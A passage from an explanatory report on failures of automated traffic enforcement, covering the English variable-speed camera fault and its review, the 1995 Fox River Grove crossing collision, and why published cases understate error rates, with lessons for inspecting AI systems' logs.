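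A driver happened to have dashcam footage that showed the mismatch after the police had wrongly issued a notice of intended prosecution. Westall writes that the fault could otherwise have stayed hidden. Avon and Somerset Constabulary alerted National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, on 25 January 2025.

National Highways was slow to act on the alert. It told the Department for Transport about a problem on the M5 motorway on 10 September, and ministers learned on 13 October that the fault was national, according to *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, transport minister Lightwood's statement to Parliament. Four days later, the company told its supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police. Stopping the system was therefore easy once someone decided to, but that decision came almost nine months after the first warning. If the errors occurred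 at a steady rate, about 400 of the 2,650 happened in that time.

The Westall Review found 10 missed opportunities to respond sooner. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* attributes them to a lack of accessible data and clear leadership. The review deserves to be taken seriously, partly because it is so critical, but Westall is a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, which oversees National Highways. The department's terms of reference, *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), also ruled out apportioning blame. That probably helped people to speak openly, but it left others to decide who should answer for the delay.

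National Highways later identified about 2,650 errors among some 6 million activations on the affected cameras. Lightwood told it to search back to 2019, when the upgrade that introduced the fault began, so the records needed to find the errors must have existed for years. Nobody had been comparing them routinely, although a computer could have done so every night.

The cancellations affected many more people than the fault did. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel a wider set of prosecutions in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. As a result, tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and police discontinued thousands of older penalties and prosecutions. Most of those drivers had presumably been speeding. If the police had been able to check each case against the sign's record immediately, they might have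 dropped only the cases affected by the fault.

In December 2025, National Highways announced a data check to prevent further wrong prosecutions (*Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly*, 2025). Joint testing with the Home Office then revealed another possible fault. National Highways estimated that the conditions that could trigger it had a probability of at most 0.1%, and there was no evidence that it had affected anyone. On 17 November 2026, the government nevertheless announced that the Home Office had revoked the cameras' type approval, the status that makes their readings easier to use as evidence (Primary Ignition, *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations*, 2026). National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, and has put extra patrols on the roads concerned.

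This case seems to weaken the German courts' grounds for relying on approved devices. The English cameras had type approval throughout the years of wrongful activations. A camera can measure a car's speed correctly and still produce a wrong fine if another machine has changed the limit. Recalculating the speed from raw measurement data would not reveal the mistake.

Ministers also made the fault seem small by repeatedly saying that it affected 0.2% of all roads in England. Ames (2026), a transport journalist, objects in the strongly critical blog post *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* that the whole strategic network is only about 2.4% of England's roads. The cameras covered 10% of that network, so both percentages are correct, but the 10% figure gives a better idea of how many drivers were exposed because motorways carry far more traffic than an average road.

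### Missing signal records at Fox River Grove

On 25 October 1995 an express commuter train hit a school bus at a level crossing in Fox River Grove, Illinois, killing seven passengers and injuring 24. The bus had stopped at a red traffic light just beyond the tracks, with its rear about 3 feet into the train's path. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a full account in *Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996).

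The signals did not use AI, but one automatic system triggered another. When a train approached, the railway's equipment sent a preemption request to the traffic signal controller, which was supposed to turn the light green so vehicles could get off the tracks. The controller first had to complete a 12-second pedestrian phase, a 4.5-second yellow and a 1.5-second all-red interval. The green therefore came 18 seconds after the request, while the railway guaranteed only 20 seconds' warning before the train arrived.

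The NTSB's letter to the US transport secretary, *Safety Recommendation* (1996), gives an approximate sequence.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 | The railway equipment signals that a train is coming |
| 12 | The pedestrian phase ends |
| 7.5 | The yellow on the main road ends |
| 6 | The light for the bus turns green |
| 5 | The train driver starts emergency braking |

Until October 1994, the signal timing had given drivers much more time to clear the crossing. They waited only 6 seconds for the green and then had at least 14 seconds to get across. The state then installed new controllers that ran the pedestrian phase automatically all day. Two weeks before the collision, the railway reduced a warning-time setting from 30 to 25 seconds without telling the state. State engineers had also misunderstood the setting, believing that it guaranteed more time than it did.

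In the first nine months of 1995, the state's contractor answered 12 maintenance calls about the signals at the two neighbouring junctions, including complaints that drivers got no green when the gates were down. Each time, and again the day before the collision, he found the timing sequence operating as programmed. His checks missed the problem because it was in the program itself. He had never inspected the signals while a 70-mph train was approaching, which was when the green was shortest.

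By then he had begun to suspect that the time of day mattered, and he was at a nearby junction that morning to watch the rush-hour traffic. The local police chief and a state signal engineer were in a parked car at the crossing, watching the lights, when the train hit the bus. All three were looking for the fault, but none could have intervened in the few seconds available.

An inspection of an AI signal system could go wrong in the same way. Engineers who use its log only to confirm that the approved version is running and doing what the vendor intended will repeat the contractor's test. One draft European standard defines traceability in roughly these terms. Engineers also need to compare the log with what drivers require, such as the time needed to get a bus off the tracks.

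Investigators had better records of the train than of the signals. A recorder on the locomotive had stored its speed and braking. The railway's recorder at the crossing should have measured the warning time for each train, but it was malfunctioning that day. The traffic signals had an event log that recorded activity in one-minute intervals. It showed a preemption at 7:10 and the return to normal operation at 7:11, which was too coarse to measure a green that lasted a few seconds. It also showed a second preemption at 7:12 that investigators were never able to explain.

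They had to estimate the green by running trains over the crossing again. The tests pointed to 2 to 4 seconds, and the signal program allowed for 2 to 6. The NTSB calculated that an average driver would need about 4.4 seconds to react to the light and pull the bus clear. At 2 seconds, even an attentive driver had no chance, while at 6 she might just have managed it. A working recorder would have shown which was true. (The board concluded that this driver, whom her passengers' shouts had distracted, did not have enough time in any case.)

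The board also thought the recorder might have helped prevent the collision. If it had been working, and if engineers had looked at its data after the earlier complaints, the contractor might have seen how little warning the railway was giving. The NTSB therefore recommended that the US government require recorders for both railway and traffic signals at new and improved crossings where the two are connected. It wanted the recorders to make it easy to see whether the signals were coordinated, and railways and road agencies to use the data in regular joint inspections. It also made a recommendation on maintaining existing recorders.

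Those recommendations are still a good test for a city that buys an AI system. A recorder that nobody maintains may fail when it is needed, and engineers can't prevent a first crash with a log they open only afterward. The state's immediate changes at Fox River Grove were simpler. It added a stop line, signs and traffic signals on the near side of the tracks, so that drivers would wait there instead.

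### How often such failures occur

Case reports cannot provide an error rate, although they often contain numbers that look like one. The MTA's bus cameras had issued more than 530,000 violations since 2019 when the 3,800 mistakes became known. That is 0.7%, but it counts only the mistakes from two faults on two routes. Nobody has published a check of a random sample of the other violations.

The English figure is more complete because National Highways searched its records for every instance of the fault, which it found in about one in 2,300 activations. The figure still excludes other kinds of error, including any that nobody knew about. Some activations never led to a penalty, so the share of fines that were wrong could be higher or lower.

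The faults that become public are probably not typical either. Suppose one in 1,000 wrongly fined drivers has both the evidence and the persistence to expose the cause. A fault that affects 2,650 drivers then has about a 93% chance of being exposed, while one that affects 100 has less than a 10% chance. Published cases would therefore mostly be large faults, or small ones that had continued for years, even if short and minor faults were far more common.

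The number of entries in an incident database is not a reliable count of failures. OECD's *AI Traffic Cameras in Athens Issue First Automated Fines* (2026) is an AI-written entry that records the launch of the Greek programme, which had sent about 130 fines by then. The monitor lists it among incidents and hazards because the fines affect people, not because any of them was wrong. A researcher who counted every such entry as a failure would include some that record no fault and miss every fault that no journalist had reported.

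Errors that benefit the driver are even less likely to be discovered. The English cameras' failure to catch some speeding drivers became known only because investigators were already examining cases in which the cameras had flagged drivers who were not speeding.

A lack of well-known failures in AI triage of emergency calls is weak evidence that the software is safe, because its errors are hard for callers to detect. Unlike a driver who receives a wrong ticket and has a document to dispute, a caller does not normally learn what priority the software proposed or whether the call-taker changed it. If an ambulance comes too late, the family may reasonably blame traffic or a shortage of crews.
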